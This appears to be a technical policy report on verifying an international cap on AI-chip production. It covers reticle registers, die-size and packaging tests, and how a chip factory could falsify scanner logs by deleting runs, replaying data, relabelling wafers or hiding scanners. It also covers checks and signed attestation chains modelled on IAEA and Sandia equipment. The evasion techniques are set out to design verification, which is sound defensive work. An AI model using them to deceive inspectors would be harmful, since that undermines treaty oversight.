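A reticle identifier has no physical connection to the circuit. ASML's *Reticle Design Manual* (2007) treats the bar code as an addition to the product image and warns that defects in the bar code can cause the reticle to be misidentified. On RIT's machine, operators type in the identifier if the reticle has no bar code. One identifier can also cover several patterns, because a reticle can hold several layers and the job file specifies which part to print. A verifier therefore needs the image's size and position as well as the identifier.

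An identifier is evidence of a product when an independent source links it to a pattern. A treaty could require a register that lists every reticle with its product, its layer and the mask shop that made it. The register would have to link each replacement reticle to the original, or a factory would appear to start a new product every time it replaced one.

The mask shop's records can support the register because the shop needs a chip's pattern to make the mask. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) describes how mask writing starts from the chip's design file, which software converts for the writing machine and breaks into simpler shapes. These records would be most convincing if they came from an independent supplier. Many leading chipmakers run their own mask shops, and would therefore control both the register and the records used to support it.

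TSMC's work for a Chinese design company called Sophgo shows how a register could be accurate and still miss an AI chip. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers that Sophgo ordered as its own product and then diverted to Huawei. The wafers supplied millions of dies for Huawei's Ascend AI processors in 2023 and 2024. TSMC presumably had the reticles, the recipes and every exposure record, but a register entry reading "Sophgo processor" would have matched the reticle. The deception came to light in October 2024, after TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, opened one of Huawei's accelerators. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) gives an early account.

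TSMC may never have searched its data for this purpose, so the case doesn't prove that the data was useless. The Bureau of Industry and Security believes that contracts could forbid foundries to analyse a customer's design file, and that it is difficult to judge a chip's performance from the file. It wrote its 2025 rule partly because of this. In its letter, the committee asks the bureau to confirm that the rule is still in force, which has been unclear since the government stopped enforcing a related one. A treaty register would need to record what a chip does, and somebody other than the customer would have to check the entry.

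Inspectors could do that by examining the reticle itself. SPTS, a subsidiary of the equipment maker KLA, describes instruments that can measure circuit features on a reticle through its protective film. Inspectors would mainly look for large, recognizable blocks. TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis* identifies matrix-multiplication blocks and high-bandwidth memory interfaces in an opened Ascend 910. The memory is added only at packaging, but its interfaces are part of the processor, so they should be visible on some of the reticles months earlier. Photographs of the dies can even show which version of a product a chip is. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compares the Ascend 910 with the 910B, which has fewer cores. Whether inspectors could do as well with reticles is untested.

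Inspectors could examine one or two reticles per product instead of all 8,100. Reticles that repeatedly expose the same wafers belong to the same product, so the verifier could use wafer histories to sort them into about 100 sets without trusting their names. This would work only if the histories were genuine. Some products also share most of their reticles and differ in a few wiring layers, so inspectors should choose a layer that shows the main blocks and keep the right to ask for others.

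The scanner may offer an easy way to check reticles between inspections. Nikon Precision's *Options and Upgrades* describes software that corrects for the heating of a reticle, with settings that can depend on how much light the reticle lets through. If that amount changed sharply while the identifier stayed the same, inspectors would have a reason to look at the reticle. An unchanged amount would be weak evidence that the reticle was the same, because many patterns let through similar amounts of light.

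### A log with one large die in each field

Suppose a log shows wafers with 20 EUV passes, a field of 26 by 32 millimetres and one die per field. If the saw map confirms the layout, the die measures a little over 800 mm². On N3P it could hold more than 180 billion transistors, six times the American threshold.

An AI accelerator fits this description well. TechSpot notes that many large GPUs and AI accelerators are close to the maximum practical size. But the largest network switches, server processors and gaming GPUs can be close enough to that size that the scanner's records would not reliably distinguish them from AI accelerators. The table lists differences a verifier could look for elsewhere.

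| Product | What inspectors would expect on the reticles | What packaging records would usually show |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerator | Large areas of matrix-multiplying circuits; usually interfaces for high-bandwidth memory | High-bandwidth memory beside the processor |
| Gaming GPU | Matrix-multiplying circuits, with interfaces for ordinary graphics memory | No memory in the package |
| Network switch | Many high-speed data links around the edge; few or no matrix-multiplying circuits | Usually no high-bandwidth memory |
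| Large server processor | General-purpose cores and large areas of on-chip memory | Usually no high-bandwidth memory |

Inspectors would naturally start with packaging records, because these are easier to check than reticles. If the factory's customer received eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory for every two dies, the product is very probably an AI accelerator. Some network chips and server processors use this memory too, so inspectors would still need to see a reticle if the declaration named one of those. Gaming GPUs are harder to classify because they can run AI software, and the treaty would have to say whether they count as AI accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis.

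A treaty could also copy the American presumption and assume that every wafer of this kind holds AI chips until the factory showed otherwise. The verifier would then only need to recognize the general type of wafer from the log, and the factory would have good reason to offer the reticle for inspection.

### Products that break the pattern

A designer can easily avoid a die-size test by dividing the processor into smaller dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C used two dies of about 665 mm², but Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950 uses two of about 400 mm², probably because smaller dies have a better yield at SMIC. Two of the newer dies could fit in one field. A designer trying to hide a processor could even split 800 mm² of logic into eight dies the size of phone chips. This would somewhat reduce performance and increase power use, because data would have to cross between the dies. The American rule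 addresses this by counting the transistors in the whole package. A treaty would need to do the same, with records that follow the dies from the wafer to the package.

Several designs can also share a reticle. UCSB Nanofab's *Stepper Mask-Making Guidelines (Generic)* says that one reticle could hold 20 variations, with the machine printing only a few of them. Companies use shared reticles to make cheap prototypes. *The ASD2 Chip for the Upgrade of the ATLAS MDT Chamber Readout* (2026) reports that shared runs produced only small quantities of a particle detector chip, whereas the first dedicated run produced about 10,000.

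Hiding mass production on a shared reticle would be expensive. If an AI die took up half the reticle and a harmless design took up the rest, printing both would waste half of every wafer. The factory could block out the harmless half, but it would then need about twice as many exposures to cover each wafer, and the log would show fields half the usual size. Shared reticles are therefore a small problem for a cap on output, but a bigger one for a ban on new designs, which a few prototypes would violate.

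A verifier reading the log could easily misclassify the base dies used in high-bandwidth memory. Each stack of DRAM dies sits on a base die, which handles communication with the processor, and some memory makers now order base dies from logic foundries. In a foundry's records, these wafers would show many small dies and a logic sequence, much like phone chips. Identifying them would give a verifier a useful count, because each stack needs one base die. But identification would require a register entry and an inspection of the reticle, since the scanner's settings don't show that a small logic die is part of a memory stack.

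A search for wafers with many EUV passes would miss AI chips made on older nodes, and this is its most serious gap. Nvidia's V100, a leading AI chip in 2017, had an 815 mm² die and was made on a 12 nm process without EUV. The Ascend 950 doesn't need EUV either, and Patel and colleagues report that SMIC had already run tens of thousands of wafers of an earlier Ascend's main die on its 7 nm-class processes.

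Most of the tests would fail to identify the 950PR, a version of the Ascend 950. Its dies are half the size of a full field, and SMIC prints them with DUV alone. Epoch AI thinks it probably uses slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory, so the packaging records might not identify it either. Each die still has room for about 45 billion transistors, enough to trigger the American presumption if the verifier had worked out the node correctly. To show that it was an AI chip, inspectors would have to find the matrix-multiplying circuits on the reticle or in a finished die.

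## How records could be falsified and which checks would show it

A verifier who uses scanner records to count wafers or identify products has to trust whoever controls those records, usually the factory itself. A factory that had exceeded its quota could leave out some runs, alter values, replay old data, relabel products or use a machine that reports no data. There appears to be no public case of a factory falsifying scanner records to deceive an inspector, so the evidence on how well a verifier could detect falsification comes from how engineers ordinarily use the data and from other industries.

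### Who might falsify, and what they control

An employee acting alone has the least control over the records. An engineer might want to hide a mistake, or might take a bribe to let a few lots through. In *NoiSense*, a study of sensors in water plants, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) consider a malicious insider the most likely attacker when an attack requires physical access. But an employee who can edit one scanner's files usually can't also edit the records of the track, the measuring machines and the factory host. Colleagues use those records to trace faults and might notice that they don't match the scanner's files.

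The factory's management can change all of these records together. It has much less control over records held by other companies, such as log files that ASML has already downloaded, invoices based on laser pulses, suppliers' sales records and the electricity company's meter readings.

A government that helps the factory falsify its records can enlist the electricity company, the customs service and domestic suppliers, and it can delay inspectors at the gate. Scher and Thiergart assume such an adversary, a state that might spend billions of dollars to evade verification. They want verification to raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, but they think weaker measures are still useful in combination. Even such a state would struggle to change records in other countries.

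The vendor could falsify records too. It might want to protect its sales, or its own government might order it to shield an ally or make a rival look guilty. ASML supplies the scanner, the YieldStar measuring machines and, through Cymer, many of the lasers, so a verifier who compared those three records would be relying on one company. Records from the factory host and from the track, which another company usually makes, are a better check on ASML.

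### Missing runs

Leaving out a run is the simplest falsification because the factory doesn't have to invent any data. It deletes the record and declares that the scanner was idle.

If the scanner numbers its log entries, deleting entries leaves a gap in the sequence. The factory could renumber the remaining entries, but they would no longer match any copy that had already left the building. The scanner, the track and the host also each record the time, and their clocks should differ by small and fairly stable amounts. An entry added later may not fit that pattern. Idle time in the scanner's log is also suspicious if the track was coating wafers at the time.

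Suppose the factory deletes the scanner's record of one pass by a lot of 25 wafers. The track still has a record of coating and developing 25 wafers, the host has a record of the carrier arriving and leaving, and the laser has fired about 750,000 pulses that match no exposure in the log. On the lot's next pass, the wafers arrive at a scanner for, say, their twelfth layer, although no scanner has a record of printing the eleventh. Since a chip can't skip a layer, either a record is missing or an unknown machine printed that layer.

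To hide a wafer lot completely, the factory has to delete the records of every pass on every scanner, along with the matching records from other machines. If each lot takes 50 passes and each deletion has a 1 percent chance of leaving a trace, the chance of at least one trace is about 40 percent for one lot and more than 99 percent for ten lots. These figures assume that the deletions leave traces independently of each other. A factory that used the same software for every deletion might leave a trace every time or never.

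The laser's pulse total reveals repeated omissions better than a single one. One lot's pass through a busy DUV scanner adds only 0.6 percent to the daily total, and the number of pulses used for calibration could easily vary by more than that. If the factory hid a tenth of the scanner's work, about 12 million pulses a day would be unexplained, and it would be hard to attribute that many to calibration.

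Electricity use is a less sensitive check. If half of a scanner's electricity use varies with production and the factory hides 10 percent of its passes, only 5 percent of the meter reading would be unexplained. A verifier who relied on ASML's published energy per pass, which changes from year to year, could miss a discrepancy of that size. The meter would be much more useful for checking a scanner that was supposed to be switched off. No published study appears to have tested how closely either pulse counts or electricity use match a scanner's exposure log.

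### Altered values and invented data

Sometimes a factory would have to invent data as well as delete it, for example to make advanced wafers look like older ones or to fill a suspicious idle week with records of ordinary production.

Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, describe three properties that false sensor data must reproduce. Readings from different sensors must agree, each reading must follow plausibly from the one before, and the data must have the right statistics, such as its average and noise. If a factory lowered the dose recorded in a scanner's log and changed nothing else, the readings would not agree, because the recorded exposure times would be too long for that dose.

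Inventing a scanner's full data would take a great deal of work. *Computational overlay metrology with adaptive data analytics* (2017) reports that a scanner and its light source produce more than 700 gigabytes a day from over 20,000 sensors. At 4,000 wafers a day, that is about 175 megabytes for each wafer pass. But a verifier is unlikely to receive all of it. If the factory handed over only a one-kilobyte summary of each pass, a forger would have far less to invent, and the verifier would have less data to test.

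Alignment and overlay are the best-studied example of two records that should agree. According to Digital Engineering 24/7, ASML developed its software for estimating overlay from alignment by pairing scanner data with overlay measurements that separate YieldStar machines had made on the same wafers. The accuracy of such estimates roughly indicates how easily a false record could be detected.

Engineers usually express the accuracy as R², the share of the variation in overlay that the model explains. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average. Published models have reached about 0.7 for a series of ion-implantation layers and up to 0.81 in another test. Jee's *Domain Knowledge-Driven Fusion Machine Learning for Overlay Prediction Enhancement*, a conference abstract by the head of the software company SemiAI, reports 0.98 and a typical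 error below 0.2 nanometres. A standard method reached 0.43 on the same task, with an error above 2 nanometres.

Now suppose that a factory replaces a wafer's alignment data with data from an unrelated wafer. Take the variance of the real overlay as 1. With genuine data, the model's mean squared error is 1 − R². With the substituted data, the prediction varies independently of the real overlay, so their variances add and the error becomes 1 + R². The error therefore grows by a factor of

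(1 + R²) / (1 − R²)

This is 2.5 for the standard method, 5.7 for a model with an R² of 0.7, and 99 for Jee's. With the better models, a verifier might need only a few measured wafers to notice the substitution.

A careful forger would copy data from a similar wafer on the same scanner. That data would share many of the same errors, so the mismatch would be smaller than these figures suggest. The check also works only on wafers whose overlay the factory measured, and factories measure few wafers in each lot (Wang, Brinster and colleagues, 2022, *Machine learning modeling using process context and exposure data for overlay prediction*).

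The bigger weakness is that the factory owns both the alignment and the overlay records. It could also use a model that predicts overlay from alignment to generate believable overlay values to match false alignment data. Jee's model was trained partly on synthetic data that imitated real process patterns, which suggests that engineers can already produce fairly realistic data of this kind. The verifier would also need genuine records to train its own model, and those would come from the factory.

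Automatic checks can miss even crude forgeries. Erba and Tippenhauer tested four published systems for detecting anomalies in industrial plants and fooled three of them without using a physical model of the plant. In some tests, holding a reading constant was enough to reduce detection to zero, although a person looking at the data would have noticed. The fourth system resisted because of the consistency properties it checked. A treaty body should try to deceive its own software before relying on it and have people look at a sample of the raw data.

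### Replayed data

Data from a real earlier run is harder to recognize as false because its noise is genuine and its sensor readings are consistent with each other. Ahmed and colleagues identified 44 industrial sensors by their noise with 90 to 97 percent accuracy. Replacing a sensor or altering its readings would change the noise, but a recording reproduces it perfectly. They therefore also propose a challenge-response test, which checks whether the sensor responds to a change that an old recording would not reflect.

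An inspector could challenge a factory in a similar way by picking a wafer that is waiting for its next layer, having a scanner remeasure its height, and comparing the result with the map on file. The inspector could also request a harmless calibration run at a chosen time and then look for it in the log. A factory would find it hard to pass either test with old files, provided it didn't know in advance what the inspector would ask for.

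The verifier can also search for copied height maps, since two wafers should never produce exactly the same one. A factory could disguise a copy with small changes, but the false map might not resemble the same wafer's maps from earlier and later layers, because a wafer probably keeps some of its shape as it moves through the factory. No one has publicly tested whether height maps could identify individual wafers reliably enough for this.

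Replayed data may also not match current conditions. Erba and Tippenhauer give the example of a security camera in a public place that shows old footage after the weather has changed. They also note that the replayed data has to join smoothly with the genuine data at both ends. A scanner's lenses warm up and the machine drifts between services, so last month's data might not fit this week's conditions.

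The best-known replay took place at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, where malicious software called Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich the uranium. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) found two quite different attacks in the code. The earlier one took over the controllers of a system that isolated failing centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the gas pressure rise. The operators' screens and the automatic alarms received the old, normal readings.

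The later attack changed the centrifuges' speed and did not use the replay, although many accounts say it did. It suspended the legitimate control program, so any display of the speeds would have kept showing the last normal values.

No check on the sensor data exposed either attack. In 2007, somebody submitted a sample of the early version to VirusTotal, a shared virus-scanning service, but no antivirus company understood it. In 2010, a Belarusian company, VirusBlokAda, came across the later version. That version spread by itself and used several previously unknown flaws in Windows, which made it much easier to recognize as malicious.

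There were physical signs at the plant before then. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports that a major problem directly affected at least 11 cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges, in one part of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010. But up to 10 percent of Iran's centrifuges broke each year anyway, so a wave of failures could have been mistaken for ordinary breakdowns. Langner thinks that experienced staff could have heard the changes in speed if they had taken off their ear protection. A simple sound recorder that the software couldn't reach might have been enough to alert them.

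The operators at Natanz were the victims of the replayed data and wanted to know the truth. In a treaty violation, the operators would be replaying the data themselves, so they would know which readings a verifier expected and could prepare for its questions.

### Relabelled wafers

A factory could falsify its logs by mislabeling wafers while leaving every measurement intact. The most obvious way is to record production wafers as test wafers or rework, since a verifier subtracts both from the total.

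These labels should match the wafers' histories. Rework should follow a poor measurement, so if the measuring machines recorded no failures, the rework label is probably false. A factory normally has little reason to put a test wafer through every layer of a finished product, but it does so with some test wafers when developing a new process. The verifier would have to find out what happened to those wafers.

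Describing one product as another is harder to detect. The scanner settings would expose a factory that declared a wafer with 20 EUV passes as an older 28 nm product. But if it declared an AI processor as a large network chip, the track, scanner and host records could all match each other and the settings. The false description would be in the register of reticles or the customer's order, as in the Sophgo case, and only an inspection of the reticles, dies or packaging records would reveal it.

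### Scanners that report nothing

An undeclared scanner produces no false record, so comparing records can reveal it only indirectly. If the factory uses it for some layers and declared scanners for the rest, the declared records will show wafers with layers missing. A careful operator would avoid this by making the secret wafers on a completely separate production line.

A separate line still needs blank wafers, reticles, photoresist and a track beside every scanner. Most advanced photoresist comes from Japanese companies, and most governments that wanted to cheat could not control those companies' sales records. If a factory bought far more resist than its declared passes could use, the verifier would have a reason to visit, although stockpiling could also explain the difference.

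The inspections and purchase monitoring that Baker proposes would help here because they don't rely on logs from the hidden scanner. Baker also proposes monitoring the factory's perimeter for machines and construction materials, which could reveal a secret line before it started operating.

### Truck tachographs and pollution monitors

Roadside checks on European trucks give some idea of how often people falsify records when they own the recorder. EU law limits drivers' hours, and a device called a tachograph records when a truck is moving. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) reports around 300,000 offences involving the equipment in nine million roadside checks in 2007 and 2008, or about 3 percent. British authorities found fraud or manipulation in 10 to 20 percent of their checks. Neither figure is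 the rate for all trucks, because police can choose to check suspicious ones and can miss fraud.

Police organizations estimated that about 30 percent of tachograph offences involved magnets or similar devices that interfere with the motion sensor's signal. Inspectors could detect this from broken seals or from impossible data, such as a truck decelerating unrealistically fast. They estimated that about another 40 percent involved misuse of the driver's personal card, often by using somebody else's. The tachograph would then record genuine measurements under the wrong name, much like a correct exposure record that lists the wrong product.

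The Commission also had doubts about the workshops that seal and calibrate the devices. Authorities had earlier linked roughly 30 percent of the workshops for older, paper-based tachographs to fraud, and tried to exclude them from the digital system. Routine audits rarely caught dishonest workshops. Arriving straight after a calibration and asking for a second one was more effective, and the Dutch authorities did this at random. Inspectors could do the same after a chip factory's own engineers service a scanner or its laser.

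Newer tachographs compare the motion sensor's readings with satellite positioning data. *Speed Consistency in the Smart Tachograph* reports tests in which this comparison could cope with data gaps, delays and simple manipulation such as scaling the speed. A cheat now has to falsify both sources and keep them consistent, which is harder but not impossible.

Tachograph fraud continued anyway. ROADPOL's *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise* reports that European police found 72,451 violations of all kinds in one week of checks during the Covid-19 pandemic. A report on roadside checks by the transport news site trans.info, which quotes the same official as ROADPOL does, lists 537 cases of manipulated digital tachographs. The low number might mean that few drivers cheat this way, or that police seldom detect those who do.

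Independent testers may falsify data when they depend for business on the companies they check, as happened in China's pollution monitoring. In 2015 the government let private companies do testing that local environmental bureaus had done before. Caixin's *How A Corrupt Testing System Left Pollution Unchecked in China* (2019) quotes an official as saying that the bureaus should not be "both an athlete and a referee". But the new companies competed on price, and falsifying data was a cheap way to win business. Fraud was still a problem years later. Yang's *Agencies warned after data breach* (2024) reports that the environment ministry publicized criminal penalties against staff at two testing agencies for fabricating documents. The people who took and analysed the samples were penalized as well as the owners. For scanners, the verifier should choose and pay anyone who services a recorder or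 audits a log.

China has since relied more on remote data. Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026) reports that on-site checks fell by nearly 40 percent in 2025 while the rate at which they found problems rose. Officials credit satellites and data analysis. This is encouraging for a treaty body that could make only a few visits, though a higher success rate per visit doesn't measure how many polluters went undetected. Envirotech Online's *How China's 2026 environmental monitoring rules are changing the procurement of instrumentation* describes rules that connect monitors at many sites directly to the authorities and require companies to report abnormal transmissions promptly and inspect or repair the equipment.

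### When one party controls every record

Harack and colleagues argue that every verification tool is imperfect and that combining tools can cover each other's weaknesses. Combining scanner records does this only if different parties control them, because if a factory can edit five databases, their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. The table shows what would defeat each check.

| Check | What would defeat it |
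|---|---|
| Sequence numbers and clocks | One party can rewrite every copy of the log |
| Scanner against track and host | The factory's management coordinates the changes |
| Alignment against measured overlay | The factory falsifies both, or ASML does where it made both machines |
| Laser pulses against exposures | The party that keeps the pulse count takes part |
| Electricity against exposures | The government controls the meter readings |
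| One layer against the next | Every pass of the hidden wafer is missing |
| Natural variation | The data is a replay or a very good simulation, or the factory only deletes records |
| Suppliers' sales against declared work | The supplies are domestic, or the factory stockpiled them earlier |

Control theorists have studied the same problem in power and water networks. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) shows that an attacker who can corrupt the measurements can easily design an attack that no monitor will detect. In one example, an attacker steals water from a reservoir in a simulated network while the false readings look normal. A factory that diverted wafers and edited its records to match would be doing much the same.

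Better software would not solve this. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) distinguishes attacks that one type of detector misses but another might catch from attacks that are undetectable. In an undetectable attack, the monitor receives exactly the data it would have received without the attack, so no detector can find it.

One sensor outside the cheat's control can greatly limit which attacks go unnoticed. In an example from *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), attackers control all the machinery and one of two sensors. An arbitrary attack will show up in the other sensor, but attackers may sometimes be able to design one that leaves its readings unchanged. A verifier's own sensor should therefore measure something that hidden production can't avoid changing. The light entering the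 scanner and the number of wafers leaving the track are good candidates.

Signatures and sealed recorders would make it harder to alter a record later, but a factory could still give a wafer a false name before the recorder logged it. The hardest case would be a state that built its own scanners, lasers and tracks and made its own photoresist, because it would control almost every record in the table. Inspectors would then have to rely on instruments they had installed and wafers they had selected themselves.

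## Making records hard to alter at the source

A verifier can make a factory's scanner logs much harder to rewrite by having a device sign each record as soon as the scanner produces it, so that any later change leaves evidence. But the device will sign a false record if it receives one, so it needs to be as close as possible to the event the record describes.

### How a signed chain works

A sensor or controller first produces a record, such as the lot name, wafer count and time of one job. The signing device then calculates the record's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the record changes. For the hash functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to construct a different record with the same hash.

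A protected chip then signs the fingerprint with a private key, a secret number that the chip generated and never releases. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that chip, but can't produce new signatures.

Each record also includes the fingerprint of the record before it. If rₙ is the nth record and H is the hash function, the record's fingerprint is

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

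The table shows a chain of three records. The fingerprints are invented and have only four characters, whereas real ones usually have 64.

| Record | Contents | Previous fingerprint | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00, lot A, 25 wafers | 0000 | 3f9a |
| 2 | 10:09, lot B, 25 wafers | 3f9a | c27d |
| 3 | 10:18, lot C, 24 wafers | c27d | 81e4 |

Suppose the factory changes lot B from 25 wafers to 5. The second record's fingerprint becomes, say, 5b06, but the third record still contains c27d. If the factory deletes the second record instead, the third contains a fingerprint that matches no record in the log. To hide either change, the factory would have to recalculate every later fingerprint and sign it again, and it can't sign without the private key.

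However, the chain can't reveal that records are missing from its end. If the factory deletes the third record, the first two still fit together. A factory that extracted the private key could also rebuild the whole chain. The last step is therefore to send the latest fingerprint out of the factory's control promptly. Because 81e4 depends on all three records, a verifier who holds it can detect a change to any of them. A real fingerprint is 32 bytes, so sending one an hour would take about 280 kilobytes a year for each scanner. A factory with a stolen key could still rewrite the past hour's records, which cover six or seven lots on a busy DUV scanner.

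Engineers call this kind of proof of a record's origin "attestation." The term also covers proof of what software a device is running, which the chip provides by signing a fingerprint of the software when the device starts.

### What nuclear inspectors require

The nearest working precedent is in highly automated nuclear plants, where IAEA inspectors sometimes share instruments with the operator because separate ones would cost too much or wouldn't fit. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) sets out the agency's conditions. A senior official has to approve each arrangement, and specialists have to look for weaknesses in the system as the two sides will use it. The equipment stays under seal, and the operator can't open it unless an inspector is present. The agency approves and installs every software update. Cryptographic protection has to begin before an adversary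 could modify the data, and it has to show that the data came from the right sensor in the right period.

The agency designs these measures against an operator with a state's resources. It assumes the operator knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. It also assumes the operator can obtain a copy of the equipment to practise on, exploit software flaws that are not yet public, and exactly counterfeit any enclosure it damages. A verifier should assume that a country that makes advanced chips is at least this capable, since it has many people who can take electronics apart.

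If the operator's equipment does not meet the conditions, the agency can add safeguards or use the data only to check consistency with other evidence. By that standard, today's scanner logs would be supporting evidence at most.

The agency also requires the operator to submit its declaration before seeing the inspectors' data. Every instrument has some measurement error, and an operator who saw the inspectors' reading first could adjust its declaration to exploit the error. The IAEA's 2011 equipment handbook describes an automated version of this procedure, introduced in 2009, which checks the operator's encrypted declaration before releasing the shared data. A chip treaty would need the same rule. If a recorder had missed 100,000 exposure passes, a factory that saw the recorder's total before declaring could leave the same number out of its declaration.

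The IAEA collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. Its newer cameras have three layers of cryptographic protection inside housings that show signs of damage if somebody opens them. The IAEA's 2025 report on safeguards gives the availability of its cameras, monitoring systems and electronic seals as more than 99.9 percent. That figure counts breakdowns, so it doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the equipment. Little is public about tampering. Tolk and Zendel write that "I don't know" is the only valid answer an inspectorate without adequate protection can give when asked whether anyone has tried to tamper.

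### A trial on a plant's own instruments

Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, developed the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) for instrument cables that closely resemble a scanner's link to the factory host. *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, describes a box less than 10 centimetres long that fits into the cable near the sensor. The operator's signal runs straight through the box, even when it has no power. The box copies the signal, adds the time, signs and encrypts the result, and sends it to the inspectors' computer. Electrical isolation stops anything from travelling back into the operator's line.

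In 2015 Sandia and Euratom, which inspects nuclear material for the European Union, tried two of these boxes at the Springfields fuel factory in England. They put one on a barcode reader and the other on a scale at a gate for uranium cylinders. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (Thomas, Hymel and colleagues) reports that the boxes recorded 698 barcode readings and 663 weighings over nine months. The copies matched the operator's records completely, and the operator reported no interference with the plant. The result is encouraging for scanners because they read codes on reticles in much the same way. But the operator was cooperating, so the trial showed that the boxes copied data accurately without testing whether they could resist an operator who tried to cheat.

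The trial still exposed several weaknesses that a cheat could have used. *EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016) reports that the clock reset whenever the power failed. The box also couldn't detect someone unplugging the operator's cable or sending data along its unused wires, and it had no sealed enclosure to protect its keys. The next version had a clock with its own battery, sensors for the cable and a circuit that destroys the private key within about 50 microseconds of detecting tampering. The parts cost about $370 a box in a batch of ten, which is negligible compared with the price of a scanner. Signing takes about 5 milliseconds, whereas even a fast scanner takes about 12 seconds to expose a wafer.

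### Four places for the signing device

Nobody appears to have published a trial of such a device on a scanner, so the table's entries for downtime and older machines are estimates based on how the equipment works.

| Place | Who has to cooperate | What it can record | Downtime | Older DUV machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner's controller | Vendor and factory | Nearly everything in the scanner's log | None if the vendor builds it in; a service stop and retesting if it comes later | Difficult |
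| Light source | Laser maker and factory | Pulses, which show wafers and shots but not products | Little, if engineers fit it during planned laser maintenance | Usually possible |
| Link to the factory host | Factory | Messages between the scanner and the host | Minutes to connect a cable, plus testing | Probably the easiest option |
| Verifier's own recorder | Factory and host state | Only what its own sensors measure | From none to several hours, depending on the sensor | Possible, since it doesn't need the scanner's electronics |

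A chip in the scanner's controller would sign the most detailed data at the earliest point. But ASML, Nikon and Canon would each have to design one, and a verifier would have to trust the vendor's software, which creates the records before the chip signs them. Adding the chip to existing scanners would be much harder than including it in new ones. Tolk and Zendel warn that adding authentication to finished equipment has proved expensive and may be impossible. If the MATCH Act or a similar law ended servicing in China, ASML could not install the chips there. Scanners stay in use for decades, so waiting for new models to replace them would take far too long for a treaty that had to start soon.

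Signing at the light source is more practical for DUV machines, because factories can already add Gigaphoton's monitor to lasers they own. The signing chip should be in the laser's cabinet, not at the other end of a cable. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) describes a nuclear plant where long cables carried unsigned data from the sensors to the electronics. Workers later had to install several hundred metres of tamper-indicating conduit with sealed junction boxes, and inspectors had to check all the seals. Putting the electronics closer to the sensors would have avoided much of this expense. Even with signing at the laser, a factory could connect its scanner to an undeclared laser, so inspectors would have to seal or check the beam path. On an EUV scanner, the light source is part of ASML's machine, so ASML would have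 to help with signing there.

Protecting records on the link to the factory host would require the least help from the vendor. Many older machines send their messages to the host over RS-232, the type of serial cable for which Sandia built the Springfields boxes. Newer scanners use Ethernet and would need another version of the box, which Hymel and Thomas expect to be simple to make. The latest box couldn't handle all the raw data from a scanner and its light source, which produce 700 gigabytes a day. That averages about 65 megabits a second, more than 40 times the box's limit. But the host usually receives a much smaller selection of this data.

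Under the GEM standard, the factory decides which data the scanner reports, so it could tell the scanner to stop reporting reticle identifiers. But the host sends that instruction over the same link that carries the reports, and an EDAS box copies messages in both directions, so the change would appear in the signed record. A bigger gap is that operators can run many scanners from the machine's own console with the host disconnected, and the box would then record no messages.

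A recorder with its own sensors could show that the scanner was working during that silence. A current sensor can clamp around a power cable without cutting it, and an optical counter can count wafers as they leave the track. A light sensor in the laser's beam would be more accurate but harder to install, because engineers would have to open the sealed beam path and retest the scanner. None of these sensors can identify the product. For existing factories, the best combination is probably a box on the host link, which shows the declared jobs, and a separate recorder, which can reveal work that the box missed.

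Stopping each of the 20 EUV scanners in the earlier example for eight hours would prevent at most 32,000 passes, equivalent to 1,600 wafers, or a little over 0.1 percent of the factory's annual output. Chipmakers would probably worry more that a new device might disturb the scanner, because an overlay error that went unnoticed for a week could ruin far more wafers than the installation delayed.

### False readings with valid signatures

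Attestation proves which device produced a record, but the device may have measured something misleading. If a factory puts the wrong code on a reticle, the scanner reads the code correctly and the chip signs it. Tolk and Zendel list this kind of deception among an adversary's options. For example, a plant could place shielding or an extra radiation source near a nuclear instrument to change its reading without touching it. Similarly, a chip factory could power a scanner through a second cable that the verifier's sensor doesn't surround.

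Signing still makes these deceptions harder because the factory has to commit to a false record at the time of exposure, before it knows which wafers inspectors will select or which records they will compare. The false record then has to stay consistent with everything that happens to the wafer over the next three months, and the factory can't correct a mistake later.

The physical protection needs checking too. Tolk and colleagues say that inspectors have to examine every tamper-indicating surface, systematically and at random, and may need scaffolding to reach some of them. In a chip factory, the inspectors would have to work in a clean room, where every visitor and tool can bring in particles. Using sensors that report intrusions automatically and keeping the sealed area small would reduce the number of visits.

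### Who holds the keys and updates the software

If the vendor loaded the private keys, it could keep copies and forge records, perhaps on its government's orders. If the verifier loaded them, a state accused of cheating could say that the verifier had forged the evidence. The chip should therefore generate its own key, and both sides should record the matching public key before installation. The early EDAS prototype sent its public key when it connected to the inspectors' computer, so an impostor box could have sent its own key and passed as genuine unless the inspectors already knew the real one. The later version has a key exchange designed to resist such attacks.

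A treaty could go further and require two chips, one supplied by each side, to sign every record. Neither side could then forge a record alone, but a failure of either chip would interrupt the chain.

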